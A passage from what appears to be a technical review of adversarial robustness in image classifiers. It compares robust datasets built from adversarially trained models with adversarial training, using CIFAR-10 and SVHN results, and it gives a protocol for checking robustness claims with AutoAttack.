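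The order reversed when the researchers degraded the test images with blur, noise, contrast changes and JPEG compression, none of which were designed to fool a classifier. The ordinary model's balanced accuracy fell to 24.89% on PathMNIST and 27.72% on OctMNIST, while the adversarially trained model kept 45.78% and 60.90%. The models trained only on perturbations dropped to slightly above chance on every dataset except PneumoniaMNIST. A hospital that changes its scanner or file compression could lose some of the accuracy that non-robust features provided, although Mouton and colleagues tested artificial changes, not images from another hospital.

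### When useful features mislead

*Natural Jammers* attributes some mistakes on unmodified images to non-robust features. The researchers found these mistakes by comparing a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

| Result on unmodified images | Number of images |
|---|---|
| Both models right | 33,071 |
| Only the standard model right | 5,002 |
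| Only the robust model right | 2,140 |
| Both models wrong | 9,787 |

If non-robust features caused all the disagreements, they would help the standard model on 5,002 images and cause mistakes on 2,140, a net gain of 2,862 images, or 5.7 percentage points of accuracy. Training on average loss would still favour these features.

The number of images on which these features do harm is uncertain. Any two models disagree on some images, even two standard models trained separately, so some of the 2,140 mistakes would probably have appeared with any second model. *Natural Jammers* reports no comparison between two standard models.

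To test whether fine detail was responsible, the researchers removed high spatial frequencies from the 2,140 images. The standard model then classified 31.8% of them correctly. This fits the idea that fragile detail had misled it, but the selection of the images exaggerates the effect. The model had misclassified all of them before filtering, so any change to its answers could only raise its accuracy. Applying the same filter to the images that both models got wrong would be a useful control.

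The researchers also transplanted the fine detail of these images into pictures that both models classified correctly. Only 0.17% of the combined pictures received the same wrong class that the standard model had given the image supplying the detail. Whether the detail is harmful therefore depends on the rest of the image.

Small crops had a similarly unpredictable effect. When the researchers trimmed 2% from the edges and resized the images, 738 of the 2,140 no longer met the condition that only the robust model was right, but 873 others now did. Many of the affected images may lie close to a class boundary, where almost any small change can alter the answer. The features also harm different images in different models, and different architectures usually shared less than 15% of their combined affected images. Removing the affected images from a dataset would therefore not protect the next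 model trained on it.

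## How to build a robust dataset and test a model trained on it

Another way to protect the next model is to modify its training images. Ilyas and colleagues changed every image in a training set so that, ideally, only robust features would still predict the label. If this worked perfectly, standard training on the new images would produce a robust model, and only the person who built the dataset would need to do adversarial training.

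### Rebuilding images to match a robust model

The construction needs an adversarially trained source model. Let $g(x)$ be the list of numbers that this model's representation layer computes from an image $x$. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, the procedure is as follows.

1. Pick another training image $x_0$ at random, without regard to its label.
2. Compute the distance $\lVert g(x_0)-g(x)\rVert_2$ between the two representations.
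3. Move the pixels of $x_0$ a fixed distance in the direction that shrinks this number fastest.
4. Clip any value that has left the valid range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2, using the changed image in place of $x_0$.
6. Store the final image, $x_r$, with the label $y$.

In one line, starting the search from $x_0$,

$$x_r=\arg\min_{z\in[0,1]^d}\lVert g(z)-g(x)\rVert_2 .$$

Suppose $x$ is a photograph of a ship and $x_0$ a photograph of a horse. The procedure changes the horse image until the source model computes nearly the same representation for it as for the ship, then labels the result "ship". Unlike an adversarial attack, it doesn't limit the total change. For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues took 1,000 steps, each with an $\ell_2$ length of 0.1. The path can therefore be up to 100 long, while an all-black and an all-white image are only about 55 apart, so the horse image can change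 a great deal. Crawford and colleagues repeated the construction and found that the rebuilt images looked related to their new labels.

The goal is a distribution $\mathcal{D}_R$ in which the source model's features, $F_C$, are as useful as before and all other features are useless:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_R}[y\cdot f(x)]=\begin{cases}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}[y\cdot f(x)] & \text{if } f\in F_C\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

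Matching the representations satisfies the first line. Nobody can enforce the second line directly, because it covers every function that the source model doesn't compute. Ilyas and colleagues instead picked the starting image $x_0$ without regard to $y$, so its features don't predict $y$ on average. This works only if the optimisation doesn't change the features that the source model doesn't compute, which Ilyas and colleagues assumed but did not test.

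Two of the earlier toy datasets show when the assumption holds. In the noise-free Tsipras model, a robust source model uses only the strong coordinate, so the optimisation changes only that coordinate. The hundred weak coordinates keep their values from the starting example and no longer predict the label. Standard training then gives them weights near zero, so the new model is robust.

In the 100-pixel dataset, the robust feature is the sum of all the pixels divided by 10. To raise it from −1 to +1, gradient descent adds 0.2 to every pixel, which takes each one from about −0.1 to about +0.1. Each pixel now predicts the new label as well as it predicted the label in the original data, even though the source model doesn't use single pixels as features. A one-split decision tree trained on these "robust" images would be accurate and as easy to attack as one trained on the original images.

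### The control and the 2019 results

Rebuilding images might make a model trained on them more robust even if the source model isn't robust. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues ran the same procedure with a standard source model. The resulting images tend to look like their starting images. A picture labelled "ship" may still look like a horse, because small pixel changes can greatly alter a standard model's representation.

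The robust source model was a ResNet-50 trained against an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. Another version of each dataset was made by starting from random noise and taking 10,000 steps. The table gives the resulting models' accuracy on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, $\ell_2$ 0.25 | Robust accuracy, $\ell_2$ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
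| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, robust dataset started from images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, robust dataset started from noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Standard, control dataset started from images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Standard, control dataset started from noise | 45.60% | 1.50% | 0.0% |

The control models had almost no robustness, so rebuilding the images helps only if the source model is robust. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that removing non-robust features from a dataset can make standard training produce a much more robust model, and that adversarial vulnerability is therefore partly a property of the data. Their results support this at small $\ell_2$ budgets. They also reported the same pattern when the new model had a different architecture from the source model, so the images probably do not just encode the source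 model's weights.

But the new models were far less robust than the source model. At a budget of 0.5, the gap was 49 percentage points for the model trained on the dataset started from images and 41.5 for the model trained on the one started from noise.

To find where robustness was lost, Ilyas and colleagues attacked a model trained on the robust dataset, using three sets of images and a budget of 0.25. Its robust accuracy was 77.33% on the rebuilt training images, 62.49% on test images rebuilt in the same way, and 48.27% on ordinary test images. Robust accuracy therefore fell about 15 points between the rebuilt training and test images, and another 14 between the rebuilt and ordinary test images. Even on its own training images, the model was less robust than the source model was on ordinary test images.

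They also checked whether a weak attack had inflated the results by running PGD for up to 2,500 steps and, separately, by using a loss that compares class scores directly, which is less likely to fail when a network is very confident. Robust accuracy never fell by more than two percentage points. They did not try an attack that works without gradients, and AutoAttack did not yet exist.

### Later measurements

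Crawford and colleagues built their robust dataset with a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. A model trained on this dataset had 84.5% standard accuracy, not far below the adversarially trained model's 87.8%. Its accuracy against PGD was 42.2% at 3/255, but only 2.0% at 8/255. A model trained on their control dataset also had 2.0% at 8/255, so the robust dataset gave no advantage at that budget. The attack targeted one particular wrong class for each image. An attacker who can settle for any wrong class has more ways to succeed, so the true robust accuracies could be lower.

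Li and colleagues used AutoAttack to test a ResNet-18 trained with labels on a dataset from an $\ell_2$-robust source model. Its robust accuracy was 18.93% at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 and 12.37% at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. The $\ell_2$ figure is close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues measured with PGD in 2019, so little of the 2019 figure seems to be due to a weak attack.

Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022) reached a more negative conclusion in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?* They built a robust dataset from an $\ell_\infty$-trained ResNet-50 and used it to train four convolutional networks. Under PGD at 8/255, a small network with three convolutional layers kept 52.91% accuracy, compared with 31.49% for the same architecture after adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, the network trained on the robust dataset fell to 0.00%, while the adversarially trained one fell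 to 26.18%. Two larger networks also trained on the robust dataset, AlexNet and VGG11, kept 0.02% and 0.40% under AutoAttack.

The next table compares these robust accuracies, all measured on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set. "Source norm" is the norm of the attacks used to train the source model.

| Study and new model | Source norm | Attack | Norm and budget | Standard training on robust dataset | Adversarial training |
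|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawford and colleagues, ResNet-50 | $\ell_\infty$ | PGD, 100 steps | $\ell_\infty$, 3/255 | 42.2% | 83.2% |
| Crawford and colleagues, ResNet-50 | $\ell_\infty$ | PGD, 100 steps | $\ell_\infty$, 5/255 | 9.3% | 78.8% |
| Crawford and colleagues, ResNet-50 | $\ell_\infty$ | PGD, 100 steps | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 2.0% | 61.6% |
| Li and colleagues, ResNet-18 | $\ell_2$ | AutoAttack | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 18.93% | – |
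| Li and colleagues, ResNet-18 | $\ell_2$ | AutoAttack | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 12.37% | – |
| Tsilivis and colleagues, ResNet-20 | $\ell_\infty$ | PGD, 20 steps | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 7.35% | 39.17% |
| Tsilivis and colleagues, ResNet-20 | $\ell_\infty$ | AutoAttack | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 0.00% | 35.35% |
| Tsilivis and colleagues, small network | $\ell_\infty$ | PGD, 20 steps | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 52.91% | 31.49% |
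| Tsilivis and colleagues, small network | $\ell_\infty$ | AutoAttack | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 0.00% | 26.18% |

The studies' results agree more than their conclusions suggest. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, models trained on a robust dataset showed almost no robustness, except for some of Tsilivis and colleagues' networks when tested with plain PGD. At smaller budgets, some models were modestly robust.

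Li and colleagues also asked whether a robust dataset helps when the new model learns without labels. They trained encoders on the rebuilt images with the same three self-supervised objectives as before, added a linear classifier to each, and ran AutoAttack at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. They compared the resulting classifiers with a supervised model, using two robust datasets, one built from a supervised source model and the other from a contrastive one. Both source models were trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

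With the supervised source, the supervised learner had 3.52% robust accuracy, and the worst of the four objectives had 0.23%. With the contrastive source, the figures were 2.21% and 1.16%. Li and colleagues concluded that the features in a robust dataset are not generally robust, and that robustness may require changing the training as well as the data.

The construction gives little reason to expect robustness from the self-supervised models. It is meant to make leftover features of the starting image useless for predicting the label, but a self-supervised encoder is trained without labels. To reconstruct a picture that began as a horse, the encoder must represent whatever is left of the horse. Only the linear classifier added at the end is trained to predict the label, so only its training encourages ignoring those leftover features. The low self-supervised results are therefore weaker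 evidence against the idea of a robust dataset than the low supervised ones.

### Optimising the dataset against an attacker

Ilyas and colleagues never optimised for robust accuracy itself. They matched a robust model's representations and hoped that robustness would follow. Tsilivis and colleagues tried to choose the training images that lead to the highest robust accuracy after standard training. With $\mathcal{X}_S$ for the training images, $\mathcal{Y}_S$ for their labels and $f(x;\mathcal{X}_S,\mathcal{Y}_S)$ for the classifier that results from training on them, the problem is

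$$\min_{\mathcal{X}_S,\mathcal{Y}_S}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L\big(f(x+\delta;\mathcal{X}_S,\mathcal{Y}_S),\,y\big)\Big].$$

This has the same two levels as adversarial training, but the outer level adjusts training images instead of weights. For a neural network, finding out how one pixel of one training image affects the final classifier would mean following that pixel's influence through the whole training run. Kernel regression avoids this because it has a formula for the trained classifier:

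$$f(x)=K(x,\mathcal{X}_S)^\top K(\mathcal{X}_S,\mathcal{X}_S)^{-1}\mathcal{Y}_S .$$

Here $K(x,\mathcal{X}_S)$ lists how similar $x$ is to each training image, and $K(\mathcal{X}_S,\mathcal{X}_S)$ lists how similar the training images are to each other. Tsilivis and colleagues measured similarity with neural tangent kernels, which describe how infinitely wide neural networks behave under gradient descent with very small steps. They hoped that a dataset optimised for such a kernel would also work for ordinary networks.

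Changing the dataset at the outer level can make a classifier more robust, even when the dataset has only one example. If similarity is the product $a\cdot b$ and the only training example is $x_s$ with label +1, the formula becomes $f(x)=x\cdot x_s/\lVert x_s\rVert^2$. In the noise-free Tsipras model, training on $x_s=(1,0.3,\dots,0.3)$ gives the accurate but fragile classifier from earlier. Changing the example to $(1,0,\dots,0)$ makes the classifier use only the strong coordinate. It is then just as accurate and also withstands an $\ell_\infty$ attack of size 0.6, although the learning rule is the same.

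The full algorithm, adv-KIP, starts with a sample of real training images. In each round it draws another batch of real images and runs PGD on them against the current kernel classifier. It then adjusts the pixels of the sample, and optionally the labels, to lower the loss on the attacked batch. It stops when robust accuracy on held-out images no longer improves, usually within a few hundred rounds. The optimised images look similar to the originals.

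The method appeared to work when tested with PGD. A kernel classifier fitted to 40,000 original MNIST digits had 98.46% standard accuracy and 0.07% robust accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3. When fitted to the optimised digits, it had 97.67% standard accuracy and 42.94% robust accuracy. A convolutional kernel fitted to only 5,000 optimised digits had higher robust accuracy, at 76.62%, and 96.31% standard accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the best kernel reached 60.14% standard accuracy and 36.30% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255.

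Adv-KIP adds an adversarial objective to an algorithm for dataset distillation, which compresses a training set into fewer images that still train a model nearly as well. The objective was essential because compression alone did not discard fragile signals. When Tsilivis and colleagues ran the original algorithm on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy against a single gradient step was 2.50% with 1,000 distilled images and 0.10% with 10,000.

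They next trained ordinary networks on the dataset optimised for a kernel. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

| Network | Standard accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack | AutoAttack after adversarial training instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 72.10% | 67.03% | 0.00% | 26.18% |
| AlexNet | 68.87% | 49.06% | 0.89% | 18.95% |
| VGG11 | 74.88% | 53.18% | 0.27% | 24.09% |
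| ResNet-20 | 81.53% | 0.20% | 0.00% | 35.35% |

On MNIST, a small network trained on optimised digits kept about 97% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.3, slightly more than an adversarially trained network. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy fell to 0.00%, while the adversarially trained network kept 88.77%.

The small CIFAR-10 network kept 66.33% against the part of AutoAttack that uses gradients of the cross-entropy loss, but 0.00% against each of the other two gradient-based parts and 0.03% against the gradient-free Square Attack. The network had appeared robust because the cross-entropy gradient didn't lead PGD to the adversarial examples that existed. Researchers call this problem obfuscated gradients. It had mostly appeared in defences that add randomness or non-differentiable steps to a model, but here ordinary networks developed it after standard training on altered images.

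Tsilivis and colleagues traced the problem to overconfidence. As training went on, the loss and its gradient shrank towards zero on the test images the network classified correctly and grew on those it misclassified. The network ended up extremely confident about nearly every test image. Networks trained on the group's version of the Ilyas dataset behaved the same way. An adversarially trained network did not, and its confidence was lower than its accuracy.

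The timing fits this explanation. The small network's accuracy under PGD began to rise only after about 250 passes through the data, when the training loss had already reached zero. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest the delay arises because the kernel formula describes a network at the end of training. But a network that already fits its training set can lower its loss further just by becoming more confident, and this confidence makes PGD fail in the way described earlier.

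### Norm and budget

Reporting the robustness gap at only one budget can be misleading. The gap is small when the budget is close to zero, because both models still work, and small again at very large budgets, because both fail. In Crawford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the gap fell from 59.6 points at 8/255 to 12.5 at 16/255 because the adversarially trained model's accuracy had dropped to 14.2%, not because the robust dataset had improved.

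A more informative number is the share of the benefit of adversarial training that the robust dataset preserves. If $S$, $R$ and $A$ are the robust accuracies after standard training on the original images, standard training on the robust dataset, and adversarial training, this share is

$$\frac{R-S}{A-S}.$$

The table gives the share for the two studies that measured all three accuracies. Crawford and colleagues used a ResNet-18 on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers.

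| Images and study | Norm and budget | Robustness gap | Share of benefit preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues | $\ell_2$, 0.25 | 34.3 points | 56% |
| CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 49.1 points | 31% |
| CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues | $\ell_\infty$, 3/255 | 41.0 points | 48% |
| CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues | $\ell_\infty$, 5/255 | 69.5 points | 11% |
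| CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 59.6 points | 2% |
| SVHN, Crawford and colleagues | $\ell_\infty$, 5/255 | 44.6 points | 31% |
| SVHN, Crawford and colleagues | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 50.5 points | 15% |

The share falls as the perturbation budget grows, on both datasets and in both norms. It falls more slowly for house numbers, so a result on one dataset is a poor guide to the result on another.

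The $\ell_2$ budgets from 2019 are also small compared with the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. A perturbation that changes every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has an $\ell_2$ length of 1.74, more than three times the larger $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. A dataset that gives some protection against $\ell_2$ perturbations of length 0.5 may well give none against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of size 8/255.

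Tsilivis and colleagues found the same dependence when they retested the Ilyas construction. VGG11's accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.40% at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, 3.92% at 4/255, and 19.85% at an $\ell_2$ budget of about 0.25. The small network's accuracy at that $\ell_2$ budget was only 4.91%, about what Ilyas and colleagues measured for a ResNet-50 after standard training on ordinary images.

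### The dispute over augmentation

Tsilivis and colleagues trained without augmentation. Li and colleagues objected that this departs from normal practice. They tested how much augmentation matters by training on an $\ell_2$ robust dataset with different augmentations and measuring robust accuracy with AutoAttack.

| Augmentation | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, $\ell_2$ | Robust accuracy, $\ell_\infty$ |
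|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.82% | 8.24% | 4.27% |
| Flips | 79.77% | 14.23% | 8.45% |
| Crops | 80.27% | 18.83% | 12.47% |
| Flips and crops | 81.79% | 19.49% | 12.37% |
| Flips, crops and colour changes | 82.51% | 20.76% | 12.76% |

Random crops alone more than doubled robust accuracy in both norms and raised standard accuracy by less than three points. Ilyas and colleagues had also used augmentation on their robust dataset, so the retest without augmentation was not directly comparable to theirs.

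Augmentation explains only part of the disagreement. Without it, Li and colleagues still measured 4.27% in the $\ell_\infty$ norm at a budget of 4/255, while Tsilivis and colleagues' ResNet-20 had 0.02% at the same budget. The two groups used source models trained against different norms. Li and colleagues also trained for 50 passes through the data, while Tsilivis and colleagues trained most of their CIFAR-10 networks for 2,000, which gave those networks much more time to become overconfident.

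Tsilivis and colleagues' method of selecting models may have made this worse. They used accuracy under PGD both to choose learning rates and to decide when to stop training. Among networks that are all easy to fool, this rule favours those whose gradients make PGD fail. In Li and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, accuracy was 14.35% under PGD and 12.37% under AutoAttack, so PGD overestimated robustness only slightly. The obfuscated gradients therefore come from the dataset and the training recipe together.

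Augmentation also has limits. Crawford and colleagues used it too, and their model still had only 2.0% robust accuracy at 8/255.

### Starting image and source model

In Ilyas and colleagues' experiments, starting from noise instead of a photograph raised robust accuracy from 21.85% to 29.40% at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, but made almost no difference at 0.25. The gain may be because noise contains no leftover patterns from another photograph. But the noise version also ran for ten times as many steps, so it may instead have matched the source model's representations more closely. Running both versions for the same number of steps could separate the two effects.

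The choice of source model also affects robustness. In Li and colleagues' tests, a dataset from an $\ell_2$-robust source gave 18.93% robust accuracy at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, compared with 14.14% for a dataset from an $\ell_\infty$-robust source. That is unsurprising, since the first source model had trained against the same norm as the test, but its dataset also did better under $\ell_\infty$ attacks of 4/255, with 12.37% against 3.52%. A new model therefore won't necessarily resist the attacks that its source model resisted. These results don't prove that $\ell_2$ sources are better, because the source networks and some training details may also have differed.

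### A protocol for checking a robust dataset

1. **Fix the claim.** State the norm and at least three budgets before running any attack. Include the budget that the source model trained against.
2. **Train the comparison models.** Use one architecture and train it four ways: standard training on the original images, on the robust dataset and on a control dataset from a standard source model, and adversarial training on the original images.
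3. **Use a normal training recipe.** Include the usual augmentation and number of passes through the data, then repeat the training without augmentation to see how much the result depends on it.
4. **Keep PGD out of model selection.** Choose the learning rate and stopping point by standard accuracy, or by AutoAttack on held-out images.
5. **Attack ordinary test images.** Run AutoAttack on the original test set, because robust accuracy on rebuilt images can be much higher. Report each part of AutoAttack separately. If accuracy is high against the cross-entropy part and close to zero against the others, the gradients are misleading the attack.
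6. **Question any result that beats adversarial training.** The small network did so under PGD on both kinds of altered dataset, and AutoAttack then fooled it on every image.
7. **Raise the budget until the model fails.** An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5 allows an attacker to turn every image the same shade of grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If the measured accuracy is still above that level, the attack isn't working.
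8. **Change the learner.** Repeat the test with other architectures and several random seeds. A dataset that makes only one kind of network robust may still be useful, but the claim should name that network.
9. **Report the share of benefit preserved.** Give it for every budget, together with the standard accuracy of all four models.

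## Which features a model trained on a robust dataset uses

The protocol can show that a model trained on a robust dataset gains only part of the benefit of adversarial training, but not why. The two main possible explanations are that the model relies on robust features but still has blind spots an attacker can exploit, or that it has learned non-robust features again, although the dataset was meant to make them useless. Repairing blind spots would close the robustness gap in the first case but hardly help in the second.

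### Measuring what an attack changes

Crawford and colleagues test the attacked image on other models to tell whether the perturbation changes a predictive feature or is an adversarial bug, which exploits a blind spot in one network's weights. Networks that differ only in their random seeds have probably learned much the same predictive features, so a perturbation that changes one of those features should affect all of them. An adversarial bug should leave the other networks almost unaffected.

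For each model they attack, Crawford and colleagues train four more from different seeds, using the same architecture and training procedure. The average of the four models' class probabilities is the ensemble output $\tilde f(x)$. For an image $x$ of class $y$ and an attacked version $x'$ that the original model assigns to class $t$, the score is

$$JS_\Delta=\frac{\mathrm{JS}\big(\tilde f(x),\tilde f(x')\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{JS}\big(\tilde f(x_1),\tilde f(x_2)\big)\big]},$$

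where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are random unmodified images of classes $y$ and $t$. JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance between two sets of probabilities $p$ and $q$. In its usual form,

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_c p_c\log_2\frac{p_c}{m_c}+\tfrac12\sum_c q_c\log_2\frac{q_c}{m_c}},\qquad m=\frac{p+q}{2}.$$

It is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when they have no class in common. The denominator is needed because a more confident ensemble puts all classes farther apart.

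Suppose there are only two classes, cat and dog, and an attack makes one model call a cat a dog. On the original picture, the four other models give "cat" probabilities of 0.97, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.92, which average 0.95. On the attacked picture they give 0.96, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.87, which average 0.92. The distance between (0.95, 0.05) and (0.92, 0.08) is 0.052. If unmodified cats and dogs are typically 0.845 apart, the score is

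$$0.052/0.845=0.06.$$

The next table gives the scores for other possible reactions to the same attack.

| Ensemble's reaction to the attacked cat | Average "cat" probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.92 | 0.06 |
| Slightly less confident | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| One model fully fooled, three unaffected | 0.725 | 0.32 |
| Evenly split between the classes | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Nearly certain of "dog" | 0.10 | 0.93 |

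A score near 0 means the ensemble barely distinguishes the two pictures, so the attack was an adversarial bug. A score near 1 means it distinguishes them as strongly as an ordinary cat and an ordinary dog, so the attack changed features that all the models use. Crawford and colleagues expect attacks to lie on a continuum between these extremes, and they report the shares of attacks that score below 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10.

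Even 0.10 is a strict limit. In the example, the ensemble still predicts "cat" at any score below about 0.54, so an attack that scores above 0.10 may not fool the ensemble. The score is also coarse because the ensemble has only four members. If one of them shares a weakness with the attacked model, the score rises from about 0 to 0.32, and the attack no longer counts as a bug.

Two earlier results support the measure. New models learned almost nothing about ordinary images from non-transferring perturbations like those of Nakkiran, and these perturbations usually stopped working under augmentation. Crawford and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images. The loss formed a sharp dip around an adversarial bug, so a small random change could move the image out of the dip. The loss around high-scoring attacks was about as smooth as around ordinary photographs.

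A high score is harder to interpret than a low one because the ensemble members have the same architecture and may share a weakness that other architectures lack. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) compares 69 architectures by how well attacks transfer between them, and reports that changing the architecture affects transfer more than changing the starting weights or training settings. A perturbation could therefore affect every ResNet-50 in an ensemble but do little to another kind of network.

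The ensemble's members also learn from the same images, so they can share a weakness that raises the score even when the data contain no predictive feature, as the random-label experiments of Vardi and colleagues suggest. A high score would be more convincing if the ensemble included other architectures and its members learned from separate samples of images.

### Scores for the three kinds of model

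Crawford and colleagues ran a 100-step PGD attack on each model and scored only the attacks that changed the predicted class. They used ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 for SVHN. For each $\ell_\infty$ budget, the table gives the share of successful attacks that scored below 0.10.

| Images | Training | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 64.3% | 39.6% | 14.5% | 0.2% | – | – |
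| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | – | – | 42.8% | 36.6% | 24.5% | 3.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard, on the robust dataset | – | 40.3% | 30.9% | 9.6% | – | – |
| SVHN | Standard | – | 34.7% | 21.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% | – |
| SVHN | Adversarial | – | – | 14.2% | 9.4% | 7.0% | 1.3% |
| SVHN | Standard, on the robust dataset | – | 31.9% | 22.9% | 14.0% | 2.2% | – |

In every row, the share falls as the budget grows. Small perturbations often succeed through bugs, and larger ones mostly change features that the other models also use. Crawford and colleagues suggest that exploiting a bug takes a smaller perturbation than changing a feature, but that gradient-based attacks tend to change features once the budget is large enough. A low share therefore doesn't mean that a model has few bugs. PGD returns only one perturbation per image, so an image with a high-scoring attack may also have a bug that PGD didn't return.

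At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 9.6% of the successful attacks on the model trained on the robust dataset scored below 0.10, compared with 36.6% for the adversarially trained model. Each percentage is a share of that model's successful attacks, and far fewer attacks succeeded against the adversarially trained model, so its higher percentage does not by itself show that adversarial training produces more bugs.

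Converting the percentages to shares of all test images removes this problem. The drop from standard to robust accuracy is roughly the share of images that the model misclassifies only when attacked. For the adversarially trained model at 8/255, the drop is $87.8-61.6=26.2$ points. Of these, 36.6%, or 9.6 points, come from low-scoring attacks. The other rows are calculated the same way.

| CIFAR-10 model | Budget | Images lost to attacks | Score below 0.10 | Score of 0.10 or more |
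|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 5/255 | 9.0% | 3.9% | 5.1% |
| Standard, on the robust dataset | 5/255 | 75.2% | 23.2% | 52.0% |
| Adversarial training | 8/255 | 26.2% | 9.6% | 16.6% |
| Standard, on the robust dataset | 8/255 | 82.5% | 7.9% | 74.6% |

At 8/255, the model trained on the robust dataset misclassifies slightly fewer images because of low-scoring attacks than the adversarially trained model does. All of its extra failures come from attacks that also affected the ensemble. If a repair blocked every low-scoring attack and PGD found no replacement, the model's robust accuracy would rise only from 2.0% to about 10%.

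Bugs matter more at 5/255 than at 8/255, with low-scoring attacks accounting for about 19 of the 66 points of extra failures at 5/255. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the gap comes from the return of non-robust features, not from missing protection against bugs. Their figures fully support this at 8/255, but at 5/255 both causes seem to contribute, although features contribute more.

Comparing the models at the same budget also misleads because a budget of 8/255 fools the model trained on the robust dataset on almost every image, but the adversarially trained model on only about a quarter. The comparison therefore sets nearly all of the first model's images against the second model's most vulnerable ones. The result changes when the budgets are chosen to give similar robust accuracy. The adversarially trained model had 14.2% accuracy at 16/255, and 24.5% of successful attacks on it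 scored below 0.10. The model trained on the robust dataset had 9.3% accuracy at 5/255, and 30.9% of successful attacks on it scored below 0.10. The two models therefore differ much less in the mix of attacks that fool them than in how large the perturbations have to be.

Crawford and colleagues directly estimated the average perturbation needed to change shared features for some models. They adapted an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, using the ensemble to compute gradients and the original model to test whether the attack had worked. On CIFAR-10, the average was 0.013, or 3.3/255, for a standard model and 0.051, or 13/255, for an adversarially trained one. They did not report this figure for the model trained on the robust dataset. A value near 3/255 would be better evidence for their conclusion than the shares at fixed budgets.

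The results on house numbers (SVHN) support the same main conclusion as those on CIFAR-10, but the models rank differently. At 8/255 on SVHN, the adversarially trained model had the smallest share of low-scoring attacks, whereas on CIFAR-10 it had the largest. Still, low-scoring attacks caused at most 14% of the failures of the model trained on the robust dataset, so blocking them would recover no more than about 12 points of the 50-point gap. Both datasets have small images and ten classes, and all the models were ResNets, so neither result is strong evidence about large photographs or other architectures.

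### Rebuilding images a second time

In the second test, Crawford and colleagues examined the model trained on the robust dataset by using it as the source model for the rebuilding procedure. They call the result a second-order robust dataset.

Suppose we alter a picture of a horse until the model classifies it as a ship. The change should add something that looks like a ship if the model relies on robust features, but the picture would still look like a horse if the model relies on non-robust ones.

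The second-order images looked much more like their starting images than like the classes named by their new labels, as did the control images built from a standard model. The same happened with CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Crawford and colleagues concluded that the model trained on the robust dataset was using non-robust features similar to those a standard model uses.

This test doesn't need an ensemble, but it relies on someone comparing images by eye. That comparison cannot show whether the new model's features are as fragile as a standard model's or only closer to them than to an adversarially trained model's. The new model's robust accuracy at 3/255 is 42.2%, compared with 3.7% for the standard model, which suggests that their features still differ somewhat. The researchers could measure how far the pixels moved before the representations matched, or train a model on the second-order images and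 attack it. Robust accuracy close to the control's would confirm the visual result.

### How robust and non-robust features share a pattern

The robust dataset was meant to make non-robust features useless, but a model trained on it still uses them. Springer and colleagues had suggested in 2021 that robust and non-robust features can be entangled, meaning that both depend on the same pattern. For example, a robust feature might respond to a whole dog, while a non-robust one responds to a small part of it, such as the nose. Alternatively, a non-robust feature might respond to an artefact, a signal that happens to predict the label but has nothing to do with the visible object.

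If a fragile signal is an artefact, a robust source model does not use it, so rebuilding an image is unlikely to copy it. If the signal is part of the dog, adding a dog to the rebuilt image should also add the signal, much as raising the sum in the 100-pixel example also raises every pixel.

To test this, Springer and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on small adversarial perturbations and evaluated them on rebuilt CIFAR-10 test images. One model learned from a set with random labels and another from a set with rule-based labels. The source models for the test images were adversarially trained against different $\ell_2$ budgets. The table lists the accuracies. Guessing would give 10% on average.

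| Training | Ordinary test images | Rebuilt, standard source | Rebuilt, source ε = 1/16 | Rebuilt, source ε = 1/4 | Rebuilt, source ε = 1/2 | Rebuilt, source ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 94.1% | 58.3% | 79.9% | 75.1% | 69.2% | 56.3% |
| Adversarial, ε = 1/2 | 86.5% | 9.93% | 18.2% | 70.5% | 86.5% | 70.0% |
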